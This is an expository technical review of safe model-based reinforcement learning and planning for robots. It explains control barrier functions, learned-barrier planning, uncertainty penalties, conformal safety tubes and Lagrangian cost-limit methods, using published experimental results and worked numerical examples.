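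Whether that is an improvement depends on what the obstacle represents. Leaving a lane to get around a box is sensible, but if the forbidden region contains a person, the robot should stop. TierCEM can also put safety ahead of progress, and with that setting the robot stalled in the lane experiment, as it had under Wen and Topcu's rule.

### Danger beyond the horizon

A plan can also satisfy every constraint and still lead to an accident just past its last step. Suppose a robot travels 0.2 m per step and can reduce that distance by 0.01 m at each step. It needs 1.9 m to stop, but a five-step plan at full speed covers only 1 m. By the time a wall appears in the plan, the robot can no longer avoid it by braking.

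A longer horizon helps but takes more computing time, and it makes safe plans harder to sample. A cost critic can estimate the harm beyond the horizon, if its estimate is good. Control engineers have another option, which is to restrict how fast the robot may approach danger while it is still far away. For this they use a control barrier function, usually written h. It is positive at safe states, zero on the boundary and negative at unsafe states. In the simplest case, h is the distance to the nearest obstacle. In discrete time, the condition on each step is

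$$h(x_{k+1}) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,h(x_k), \qquad 0<\alpha\le 1,$$

where x_k is the state at step k and α is the largest share of the remaining distance that the robot may use up in one step. If α is 0.05 and the robot is 1 m away, it must still be at least 0.95 m away after one step, about 0.60 m after ten and 0.21 m after thirty. As long as it starts in a safe state and meets the condition every time, h never becomes negative. Setting α to 1 removes the early restriction and requires only that the next state be safe.

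*Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath, 2020) compared the two kinds of constraint on a simulated point mass avoiding a circular obstacle. The planner knew the exact equations of motion. With an ordinary distance constraint and a five-step horizon, it reached a state from which it could find no valid plan. Horizons of 7, 15 and 30 steps worked, but the path touched the edge of the obstacle every time, and the average planning time rose from 0.033 to 0.062 seconds. With a barrier condition, five steps were enough. The smallest distance to the obstacle was 0.11 m with α at 0.5 and 1.48 m with α at 0.1, and planning took 0.028 seconds.

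A small α makes the robot more cautious, but it may also leave the robot with no permitted action. For example, a fast car close to a wall cannot brake hard enough to meet a strict condition. Zeng, Li and Sreenath (2021), in *Enhancing Feasibility and Safety of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, reduced this problem by letting the planner exceed the rate of approach that α allows, with a penalty in its objective. The planner must still keep h at or above zero, so the car's plan cannot include a collision.

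The guarantee also requires h to be a valid barrier, meaning that every safe state has some available action that meets the condition. Distance alone may not be a valid barrier because it ignores speed. *BR-MPPI* (2025) describes finding valid barriers as an active research problem and notes that controllers commonly use candidates, which haven't been proven valid. A barrier that a neural network learned from data is also a candidate unless someone proves it valid.

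### Planning with a learned barrier

Younger put a learned barrier inside a planner that improves its plans by calculation instead of relying on sampling alone. A network g takes the latent state z and predicts the distance to the nearest violation. The barrier subtracts a safety margin ε, measured in metres, and the planner imposes the usual condition at every step of the plan:

$$h(z)=g(z)-\varepsilon, \qquad h(z_{k+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(z_k), \qquad \alpha=0.05.$$

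For instance, with a margin of 0.2 m and a predicted distance of 0.7 m, h is 0.5. It must be at least 0.475 after the next step, so the robot may get at most 2.5 cm closer.

The difficulty is that neural networks make both the objective and the constraints irregular, and a solver can get stuck on a poor plan. A convex problem has no such traps. If no small change improves a solution, nothing else does either. Successive convex programming therefore replaces the hard problem with a series of convex ones. *Iterative Convex Optimization for Model Predictive Control* (2022) had already applied a similar method to barrier constraints with known dynamics. Younger's version works inside a learned world model:

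1. The planner starts from a complete plan and uses the model to predict the states it leads to.
2. Around that plan, it replaces the learned dynamics, rewards, final value and barrier with linear approximations. These show how a small change in each action would alter the predicted reward and the distance to danger.
3. It solves the resulting convex problem. A penalty discourages large changes, because the approximations are accurate only near the starting plan. The solver may break the barrier condition at a high price, so that it always returns an answer.
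4. It runs the new plan through the full learned model. If the plan achieves at least a quarter of the improvement that the approximations predicted, the planner accepts it. Otherwise it rejects the plan and tries a smaller change.
5. It repeats the process until the changes become very small or it has done 40 iterations.

In this scheme, the barrier helps direct the search. When a plan passes too close to a hazard, the planner can use the linear approximation to see which changes to the actions would increase the distance, so it doesn't have to rely on sampling a safer plan by chance.

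The approximations have to be good enough for this to work. Younger used smooth activation functions and limited the size of the network weights, which together put a bound on the error:

$$\|f(x+\Delta)-f(x)-\nabla f(x)\Delta\| \;\le\; \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2.$$

The left side is the error in the linear prediction of the network's output after a change Δ. The constant β limits how quickly the network's slope can change. Halving Δ cuts the largest possible error to a quarter, so the planner takes smaller steps when its predictions fail.

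If the process converges and the plan meets the barrier condition throughout, Younger calls the plan certified. To a first approximation, no small change would improve such a plan. The certificate applies only to the learned model, so a certified plan can still end in a collision if the model is wrong.

The method is also local, so its result depends on the starting plan. If that plan passes to the left of an obstacle, the method may never find a better route on the right. Younger therefore ran a small MPPI search first, with six rounds of 512 sequences, and started from the better of its result and the previous plan.

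### How well it worked

Younger tested the planner on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which the Point robot drives to a series of goals. The easier task has eight hazards, and the harder one has ten hazards and ten vases, where touching a vase also counts as a violation. The world models learned only from recorded data, about 0.88 million steps for the easier task and 1.15 million for the harder one.

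Each episode ended at its first violation, a much stricter standard than an average cost of 25. The violation rate here is the share of episodes that ended this way. The main comparison covered two world models, four safety margins and 30 layouts, or 240 episodes for each planner. Younger ran every planner on the same layouts, so the results could be compared in pairs. To equalise computing time, Younger had the MPPI and cross-entropy planners draw 65,536 sequences per round, 128 times as many as the small search that the new planner starts with. Both used the same learned barrier as the new planner and ranked any plan that broke it below every plan that met it.

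The new planner had a violation in 21% of episodes, and each sampling planner had one in 25%. The difference from MPPI was 3.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 9.0 points in the new planner's favour to 1.5 points against it. The interval for the cross-entropy method also included zero, so the experiment did not establish that either difference was real. Without the sampled start, successive convex programming had a violation in 58% of episodes. The sampled start clearly reduced violations, but there is only weak evidence that the convex steps did.

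The evidence for the new planner is weaker still with more data. Younger trained six world models with different limits on their weights, and the main comparison used the two with the intermediate limit. Across all six models and 720 pairs of episodes, the new planner's violation rate was 0.1 points lower than MPPI's and 0.7 points higher than the cross-entropy method's. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero.

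More sampling did not make the other planners safer either. On the easier task in the main comparison, the cross-entropy method had a violation in 18% of episodes with 512 sequences per round and 26% with 65,536. MPPI's rate went from 23% to 24%. If the planners had mainly been failing to find safe plans, 128 times as many samples should have helped. The results suggest that errors in the learned model or barrier mattered more than the search, at least for a robot with only two controls. Plans for such a robot are easier to search by sampling, and Younger acknowledges that the tasks favour this approach.

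The new planner did better on reward when it looked further ahead. On the easier task, its return was higher than the time-matched MPPI and cross-entropy planners' by 0.65 and 0.93 with a 20-step horizon, and by 1.13 and 0.98 with 30 steps. Violations at those horizons were too rare to compare safety. But the new planner took 2.2 to 3.6 seconds to plan each action, and with a 20-step horizon the samplers earned a similar return in far less time, using just 512 sequences. Even with a ten-step horizon, the new planner needed 0.4 to 0.7 seconds per action, which is too slow for many robots.

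### When a larger margin makes things worse

The safety margin had a much larger effect than the choice between the new planner and the samplers. On the easier task, the new planner's violation rate fell from 57% with no margin to 7% with a margin of 0.5 m. But the robot's return peaked at 1.9 with a margin of 0.1 m and fell to 0.6 at the largest margin.

On the harder task, the violation rate fell from 37% with no margin to 13% with margins of 0.1 and 0.2 m, then rose to 43% at 0.5 m, where the average return was negative. The samplers followed the same pattern.

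The crowded layout may explain this. The simulator scatters the ten hazards and ten vases over a square with an area of 16 m². With a 0.5 m margin, the circles the robot must avoid have a combined area of more than 35 m². They overlap and extend past the edge of the square, but they still leave few places where the barrier h is positive. If the robot is already inside the margin, h is negative and the condition requires it to move away from the nearest obstacle immediately, which may be impossible among so many others.

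The planner's records fit this explanation. On the harder task, the share of steps at which it converged on a plan that still violated the barrier rose from 0% with no margin to 26% with a 0.5 m margin. When the planner converges on such a plan, there is probably no acceptable plan nearby. A sampler's failure to find a safe plan is somewhat less informative, because it may have drawn too few candidates. But the new planner searches only locally, so a very different safe plan may still exist.

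### Warnings without a response

For each planner, with margins of 0.1 m or more, 93–98% of violations occurred within ten steps after a plan that failed the barrier condition in the model. With the new planner, a violation followed about one in 2,500 plans that met the condition and about one in 33 that failed it. The gap was similar for MPPI and the cross-entropy method, so it is due to the learned barrier and not the convex steps. The barrier depends on distance measurements, which this robot gets from simulated lidar and a robot with only a camera would lack.

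When Younger's planner cannot find a plan that meets the barrier, it has no fallback. It executes the best plan it has, and the robot continues into a situation the model has flagged as unsafe. Younger suggests using the warning to trigger a fallback controller. A backup policy such as braking would be an obvious choice.

It is still unknown how many violations this would prevent. About 97% of the flagged plans led to no violation within ten steps, either because the warning was false or because later plans avoided the violation, so a robot that braked at every warning would often stop unnecessarily. The warning also has to come early enough for the robot to brake, but the 93–98% figure counts a warning one step before contact the same as one ten steps before.

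## How do planners allow for errors in the learned model?

Younger's sampling planners were no safer when they drew more plans, so a planner also needs a way to allow for errors in the model. According to Wang and colleagues, a plan that is safe in the model may be unsafe in the world because errors accumulate over imagined steps and because optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

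Errors accumulate because each prediction is the starting point for the next. If a robot travels 0.2 m per step and the model adds 1° of heading error each time, the predicted position is about 5 cm off after five steps and more than 70 cm off after twenty.

Optimisation can lead a planner to choose plans whose costs the model underestimates. Suppose the cost limit is 2 and every available plan would really cost 3. The model's predictions are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5. About 2.3% of plans will then have a predicted cost of 2 or less. A planner that samples 512 plans will find about 12 of these, choose one and break the limit. Drawing more samples only produces more plans that wrongly appear to meet the limit.

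### Measuring uncertainty by disagreement

A planner can be more careful where the model is likely to be wrong, provided it can tell where that is. The usual method is to train several networks on the same task and compare their predictions. Liu and colleagues used four networks for the Point robot and five for the Car, and trained each on 80% of the data. For M networks f₁ to f_M, the mean prediction and the variance are

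$$\mu(s,a)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(s,a), \qquad \sigma^2(s,a)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(f_i(s,a)-\mu(s,a)\big)^2.$$

The networks' predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful, because all the networks have to fit much the same examples, but they can disagree where data are scarce. The variance of the predictions therefore serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, the part of uncertainty that comes from having too little data.

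Disagreement among learned networks gives only an estimate of model error. *BCPPO* (2026), which measures disagreement among cost critics, notes that it may reflect unstable training as well as limited data, and that neither proves an action unsafe. Disagreement also leaves out randomness in the environment. If a robot slips on half its attempts to cross a wet floor, networks with enough data will all predict the same average outcome, so comparing their predictions will not reveal the slips. Networks trained on similar data can also share an error, which comparing them cannot reveal.

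### Judging a plan by its worst prediction

Liu and colleagues run each plan through every network separately. They average the predicted rewards, but for the cost they take the worst prediction at each step:

$$c(a_{0:T-1}) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\beta^{t}\,\max_{i}\, c\big(s^{i}_{t+1}\big), \qquad s^{i}_{t+1}=f_i\big(s^{i}_t,a_t\big).$$

If four of the five networks predict that the robot will miss a hazard but the fifth predicts a collision with it, the plan counts as unsafe. A planner that checked only the average of the five predicted positions might have accepted it. The discount factor β was 0.4, so a violation at the end of an eight-step plan added very little cost. Since a safe plan must have no predicted cost, the discount matters only when every plan is unsafe. It then favors plans whose violations come late, which leaves time to replan.

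The experiments used the Goal tasks from Safety Gym, with three runs per task. The table gives the average number of violations in the first 10,000 training steps. Both comparison planners subtracted a large penalty for predicted violations. One used the ordinary cross-entropy method, and the other picked the best of 5,000 random plans.

| Task | Robust cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with penalty | Random plans with penalty |
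|---|---|---|---|
| Point, easier level | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point, harder level | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car, easier level | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car, harder level | 96 | 578 | 509 |

The robust planner had 61–95% fewer violations than either alternative, with slightly lower reward. All three planners used the same networks, cost classifier and method of estimating a plan's cost, and differed only in how they searched. The table is therefore good evidence for treating cost as a constraint, but it doesn't show how much the worst-case estimate contributed.

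*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the highest estimate from four cost critics and calls this a heuristic that makes underestimates less likely.

### Adding a penalty for uncertainty

Taking the worst prediction gives the designer no direct control over how cautious the planner is. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add an adjustable penalty. Their method, CAP, replaces the cost constraint with

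$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\kappa\,u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]\le b,$$

where u measures the model's uncertainty and κ sets the weight of the penalty. After each episode, CAP compares the cost the agent actually incurred, J^C, with the limit b and changes the weight:

$$\kappa \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\kappa+\eta\,(J^C-b)\big).$$

The step size η controls how fast κ changes. The planner becomes more cautious after an episode whose safety cost exceeds the limit, and less cautious after one whose cost is below it.

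In an example with invented numbers, a robot has a cost limit of 2 for a five-step episode without discounting, and κ is 0.5. The robot can either take a shortcut through a gap it has rarely visited or take a familiar detour.

| Plan | Mean predicted cost | Total uncertainty | Cost with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 2.5 |
| Detour | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.9 |

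Both plans pass if the planner uses only the mean predicted cost, and the shortcut looks safer. With the penalty, the shortcut fails and the robot takes the detour. Suppose the detour actually costs 1.2 and η is 0.1. The weight κ then falls by 0.08 per episode, reaching 0.18 after four episodes. The shortcut's penalised cost is now 1.86, so the planner accepts it, although the robot has learned nothing new about the gap. If the robot then has an accident on the shortcut that costs 5, κ rises to 0.48 and the planner rejects the shortcut again.

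Ma and colleagues proved that a large enough penalty would prevent such accidents. If u is at least as large as the model's error for every state and action, and has a suitable weight, any policy that satisfies the penalised constraint also satisfies the real one. For an environment with |S| states and |A| actions, where the agent has tried an action n times in a state, they derived a penalty that is large enough with probability 1 − δ:

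$$u(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{|S|}{8\,n(s,a)}\ln\frac{4|S||A|}{\delta}}.$$

The authors acknowledge that this is too conservative to use, and may leave no policy that satisfies the constraint. Their test used a grid of 64 squares with four possible moves, and set δ to 0.05. The error that u bounds can never exceed 1, but u stays above 1 until the agent has tried a move about 80 times in a square. The agent averaged only 59 tries of each move in each square, over 15,000 steps. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar guarantee for continuous states, assuming the agent already has a safe policy to fall back on.

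In practice, CAP uses rougher measures of uncertainty. On the grid, u is 1/√n. Over 100 random grids, CAP produced no policies that broke the limit in 30 rounds of training. The average was 10.2 such policies without a penalty and 0.7 with κ fixed at 0.1. CAP's return was 0.494, close to the 0.500 without a penalty. The comparison somewhat favours CAP, because it chose its initial κ by starting from a high value, such as 10, and halving it until the problem had a solution, whereas none of the fixed values was above 0.1.

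Ma and colleagues also tested CAP with the constrained cross-entropy planner on two harder tasks. In one, a simulated two-legged runner had to keep its average speed under a limit. In the other, a car that received only images as input had to drive round a track without skidding. The runner trained for 100 episodes and the car for 200.

| Weight κ | Runner: return | Runner: cost (limit 152) | Runner: unsafe episodes | Car: return | Car: cost (limit 0) | Car: unsafe episodes |
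|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,588 | 198 | 80 | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 180 | 70 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 149 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 112 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 30 |
| 10 | −37 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 52 |
| Adaptive | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 |

The adaptive weight worked well for the runner. A fixed weight of 1 prevented all violations but earned a quarter less return than the adaptive one, and a fixed weight of 10 stopped the robot from learning to run. The cost in this task is speed, so an over-cautious planner runs more slowly than the limit allows and loses reward.

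The car is a less convincing success. Its final cost was low, but nearly half its training episodes included a skid. With a fixed weight of 1, it had a third as many unsafe episodes but hardly drove. Setting the limit b to zero also means that κ can rise but never fall, because cost is never negative and so J^C − b can't be either.

The uncertainty measure u also differs between the two tasks. For the car, u is the disagreement between five networks. For the runner, it is the largest spread that any one network predicts, which may reflect randomness in the environment as much as missing data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that researchers have interpreted such penalties as measuring randomness, missing data, or both.

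### Keeping a tube inside the constraint

Robust MPC plans for a whole set of possible trajectories instead of adding a penalty. The planner calculates a region around the predicted trajectory, called a tube, that should contain the real trajectory, and it accepts a plan only if the entire tube satisfies the constraint.

The tube would soon become too wide if the robot followed its plan without correcting for errors. With an error of up to 5 cm per step, the robot could be 50 cm off course after ten steps. If it corrects half of its deviation at every step, it is never more than 10 cm off. Planners of this kind therefore choose the corrections together with the plan.

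Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, do this in the latent space of a world model that learns from images. Their planner allows for any prediction error e in an ellipsoid,

$$e^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}e \le q,$$

where Σ describes the typical shape of the errors and q sets the size. It calculates how far such errors could push the robot from the predicted latent state ζ_k at each step k, after corrections. A learned function g is negative for safe states, and the planner requires

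$$g(\zeta_k)+m+\tau_k\le 0.$$

The margin τ_k covers the width of the tube, and m covers mistakes by the network that recognises unsafe states.

Nath and colleagues set q by conformal calibration, which turns errors on held-out data into a threshold with a known error rate. Suppose a model has made 99 predictions on data it did not train on, and a designer wants a threshold that the next error will exceed at most 10% of the time. The designer sorts the 99 errors and takes the 90th smallest. The next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the threshold. In general, with n held-out errors and an allowed error rate δ, the threshold is the one in position

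$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil.$$

This works even if the model is inaccurate, because a poor model gets a larger threshold. To cover a plan of T steps, Nath and colleagues divide δ by T, so that the chances of failure at each step add up to no more than δ. For a ten-step plan with a total error rate of 10%, each step is allowed 1%, and the threshold in the example becomes the largest of the 99 errors.

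The argument holds only if the new case is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent samples from one unchanging distribution meet this condition.

The planner was tested on three simulated tasks, with about 35 trials of each. A two-jointed arm had to keep one joint out of a forbidden range of angles, a gripper had to carry a cube without rising above 9 cm, and two arms had to move a rope over an obstacle. The baseline here is the same planner without the tube.

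| Task | Safe trials, with tube | Safe trials, without | Safe and reached goal, with tube | Safe and reached goal, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Cube | 94% | 31% | 94% | 28% |
| Rope | 100% | 69% | 89% | 61% |

The tube made a large difference on the two harder tasks and added less than a tenth to the planning time. On the rope task, the robot reached the goal less often with the tube (89% of trials) than without it (92%) or with no constraint at all (100%). But the unconstrained planner was safe in only 54% of trials.

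These results are better than the theoretical guarantee. For the rope, Nath and colleagues set the error rate at 0.4. Even if that rate applies to a whole plan, the tube is only guaranteed to contain the real trajectory with a probability of at least 60%. However, 35 trials without a violation are still compatible with a true violation rate of about 8%. The experiments on real arms tested only the version without safety constraints.

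### When the planner changes the data

A planner can break the exchangeability assumption by choosing its own actions. The calibration data usually come from some other policy, and *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming*, a 2025 paper, points out that MPC leads the system into differently distributed states. This may happen in the cube task. Nath and colleagues calibrated on the kind of expert demonstrations that trained the model, and they report that this training makes the arm tend to lift the cube. Holding the gripper below 9 cm may therefore take the robot into states that are rare in the calibration data. They also confine the tube to a region that contains about 90% of the calibration states, which helps, but the robot can still visit states within that region in different proportions from the calibration data.

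Other people may also react to what the robot does. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, give the example of a pedestrian crossing in front of a slow car. Data on such crossings are not exchangeable with data collected when the car accelerates. If the calibrated tube lets the car drive faster, the pedestrian may behave differently and the tube may no longer be valid. Their method widens the tube by the largest effect a change of policy could have, then collects new data and recalibrates. This requires a known bound on how strongly people react.

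Selection is a problem even in an environment that doesn't react. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Conformal Policy Control* that using calibrated sets to select a policy voids the sets' guarantee, because selection favours options whose estimated risk is too low. The same bias made the 12 plans look safe in the earlier example. The researchers' method starts from a policy known to be safe and limits how much more likely a new policy may make any action. It calibrates that limit on the safe policy's data, accounting for the selection. They tested it on problems such as answering medical questions and designing molecules, not on robots.

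### How much caution is too much?

Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, measured the effects of allowing for too much or too little error. Their method searches for the worst plausible next state, with a calibrated limit on how far that state may be from the model's prediction. Because consecutive steps depend on each other, Seo and Bajcsy calibrate on whole trajectories and score each one by its largest error. This calibration still requires the trajectories to be exchangeable.

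In one test, a simulated car had to avoid a circle while unpredictable forces pushed it around. The researchers could calculate exactly which states were unsafe. With the calibrated limit, the method classed 7% of unsafe states as safe and 2% of safe states as unsafe. Halving the limit raised the share of unsafe states classed as safe to 27%. Doubling it raised the share of safe states classed as unsafe to 73%, which would leave the car little room to move.

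Too much caution does not always improve safety. In a simulated task where a robot arm slid one block onto another, a policy without a safety filter succeeded in 44% of trials and failed in 54%. A filter based on the calibrated method raised success to 73% and cut failures to 19%. When Seo and Bajcsy removed the part that excludes implausible states, the robot never succeeded and still failed in 43% of trials. With a different policy, the same change cut failures from 24% to 11%, but the robot again never succeeded.

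## How is a policy trained to respect a cost limit inside a learned model?

Younger's planner was too slow for many robots, and background planning avoids the delay by training a policy beforehand. A planner can enforce the cost limit by rejecting candidate plans whose predicted cost is too high, but policy training has no such list of candidates. It adjusts the policy's parameters in small steps to raise a score, so the cost limit has to be part of that score.

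### A price that adjusts itself

The Lagrangian method charges for cost at a price λ, called the multiplier:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J^R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J^C(\pi)-b\big).$$

Training changes the policy to raise this score and changes λ to lower it. If the policy is within the limit, its lowest score is its reward, reached at λ = 0. If it is over the limit, raising λ lowers its score without bound. The policy with the highest worst-case score over λ is therefore the one with the highest reward among those within the limit, which solves the original problem.

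In practice, the algorithm alternates between improving the policy at the current price and updating the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda+K\,(J^C(\pi)-b)\big).$$

The learning rate K sets how fast λ changes. CAP adjusts its weight κ by the same rule, but κ multiplies the model's uncertainty, whereas λ multiplies the cost itself.

In this example with invented numbers, the cost limit is 25, K is 0.01, and the policy starts with a cost of 45 and a penalty weight of 0.50. At that weight, training leaves the policy's cost unchanged. Each round of training lowers the cost by 10 for every 0.10 the weight is above 0.50, and raises it by 10 for every 0.10 the weight is below.

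| Update | λ, plain rule | Cost, plain rule | λ, with proportional term | Cost, with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 45 | 0.50 | 45 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 25 | 0.80 | 15 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 5 | 0.55 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.38 | 23 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 25 | 0.41 | 31 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 45 | 0.52 | 29 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 45 | 0.55 | 24 |

Under the plain rule, the cost starts 20 over the limit, so the first update raises λ from 0.50 to 0.70, and training with that λ brings the cost down to 25. The cost now equals the limit, so the second update leaves λ at 0.70. But λ is still above 0.50, the value that would hold the cost steady, so the cost drops to 5. The third update lowers λ to 0.50 and the fourth lowers it to 0.30, which makes the cost rise again. After six updates, λ and the cost are back at their starting values.

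The multiplier λ oscillates because it depends on the sum of past violations. That sum is at its highest when the cost falls back to the limit, so λ comes down only after the cost has spent some time below it. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as integral control, a term from control engineering. In one experiment with the four-legged Doggo robot, λ trailed the cost by a quarter of a cycle, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller. The plain Lagrangian method overshot the limit or oscillated, and was slow to settle, in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried.

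A larger K makes the swings shorter and smaller. With Doggo, however, a K of 0.1 made λ jump between its extremes from one update to the next, and the robot earned less reward than with a K of 0.001.

### Reacting sooner

Stooke and colleagues borrowed a better controller from engineering. A PID controller combines a proportional, an integral and a derivative term:

$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,\partial\big).$$

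Δ is the current excess, J^C − b. I is the running sum of these excesses, which never goes below zero, and K_I corresponds to K in the plain rule. ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous update, or zero if the cost fell.

The proportional term makes λ respond to the present cost as well as to its history. The right-hand columns of the table show the same example with this term added and K_P set to 0.005. λ jumps to 0.80 while the cost is high and drops quickly once the cost is under the limit. The next peak in cost is 31 instead of 45. The derivative term can raise λ while the cost is still below the limit but climbing, which helps prevent overshoot.

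Adding the proportional term reduced the total violation during training over a wide range of K_I in all four Safety Gym environments that Stooke and colleagues studied in detail. This benefit may depend on the set-up. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the PID method and TRPO with an ordinary Lagrangian penalty, even after considerable tuning. On a Goal task with the Car, the PID version had a lower average cost (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th percentile (83 against 64).

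The augmented Lagrangian is an older remedy, which dates from 1969. It keeps the plain update of λ and adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. The amount it subtracts from the reward is

$$\Psi=\lambda\,(J^C-b)+\frac{\mu}{2}\,(J^C-b)^2 \quad\text{if}\quad \lambda+\mu\,(J^C-b)\ge 0,$$

and otherwise the constant −λ²/(2μ), where μ sets the strength of the penalty. A small increase in cost now lowers the score at a rate of λ + μ(J^C − b). With λ at 0.5, μ at 0.04 and a limit of 25, this effective price is 1.3 when the cost is 45 and 0.1 when it is 15. At 12.5 or below it is zero, and training pursues reward alone.

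The squared term also fixes a problem unrelated to timing. Suppose an agent must choose one of three policies and cannot randomize among them. Their rewards are 0, 4 and 10, their costs are 0, 25 and 50, and the limit is 25. The middle policy is the best one allowed, but under the plain Lagrangian no value of λ gives it the highest score. The third policy scores highest when λ is below 0.20, and the first does when λ is above 0.20. With the squared term, at λ = 0.20 and μ = 0.01, the middle policy scores highest, with 4 against 2 for the first and 1.9 for the third. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) describes the general problem, in which gradient training on the plain Lagrangian can miss some solutions, while a large enough squared penalty makes every well-behaved solution reachable. *Augmented Lagrangian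 Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) adds that too large a penalty makes the problem numerically difficult.

The two remedies are closely related. The effective multiplier λ + μ(J^C − b) is the sum of an integral term and a proportional one. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien proved that the two methods produce the same sequence of solutions when constraints must hold with equality, and that they converge to the same set of solutions for inequality limits such as b. The proof assumes one gradient step on the policy for each update of λ. PPO and similar algorithms usually take several, so for much of safe reinforcement learning the result suggests similar behaviour but doesn't guarantee it.

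Researchers are still trying to reduce the oscillation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them. The plain and PID rules are special cases of its formula. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state. Learning these multipliers with a neural network makes the oscillation worse, so the paper uses an augmented Lagrangian to stabilize them. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, change the objective so that the optimal multiplier no longer jumps between its extremes. Their method met the limit on mean cost in all six test settings.

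### LAMBDA

None of these update rules needs a world model. A model helps by supplying simulated experience, so that many of the policy's constraint violations during training can happen in simulation instead of the real environment. Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021), in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, reported that their model-based method matched model-free ones with a tenth to a twentieth of the training samples and roughly the same violations. But a policy in training can exploit a model's errors just as a planner can.

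*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) introduces LAMBDA, which combines the augmented Lagrangian with a defence against such errors. LAMBDA represents uncertainty about its world model's weights with a Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over the weights given the data so far. Computing the exact posterior is infeasible for a large network, so LAMBDA approximates it by fitting a normal distribution to weights recorded at intervals during training. Sampling from this distribution gives several slightly different models and takes much less computation than training an ensemble.

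After each episode, LAMBDA repeats the following steps 100 times:

1. It draws recorded sequences from memory and updates the world model on them.
2. It samples five sets of weights from the posterior.
3. Starting from each recorded state, it uses each of the five models to imagine 15 steps under the current policy.
4. It estimates the reward and cost of each imagined trajectory, with critics supplying the part beyond the imagined steps. It keeps the highest of the five reward estimates and the highest of the five cost estimates, which may come from different models.
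5. It updates the critics, the policy and λ using those two numbers. The model is differentiable, so the algorithm can calculate how a small change in each action would alter the predicted reward and cost.

The policy therefore solves a problem that is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\max_{p\in\mathcal P} J^R(\pi,p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{p'\in\mathcal P} J^C(\pi,p')\le b,$$

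where 𝒫 is the set of plausible models. Suppose the five models predict rewards of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 for a policy, and costs of 14, 18, 20, 23 and 30. The average cost is 21, which is within a limit of 25, but LAMBDA uses 30, so the price of cost goes up. It uses 12 for the reward. If the optimism is mistaken, the agent finds out by trying the policy, and the new data correct the model. Liu and colleagues' planner was equally pessimistic about cost but averaged the rewards, so it had no such incentive to explore.

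Yarden As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six Safety Gym tasks with the usual cost limit of 25. LAMBDA received only camera images, while the older algorithms had a simulated lidar that sees through objects. The researchers scaled reward so that fully trained, unconstrained PPO scores 1.

| Task | Reward return | Cost return | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal, easier level | 1.08 | 11.2 | 0.034 |
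| Point, Goal, harder level | 0.90 | 9.1 | 0.043 |
| Car, Goal | 1.28 | 23.1 | 0.036 |
| Point, Push | 0.20 | 21.4 | 0.017 |
| Point, Button | 0.29 | 21.7 | 0.038 |
| Doggo, Goal | 5.40 | 11.4 | 0.046 |

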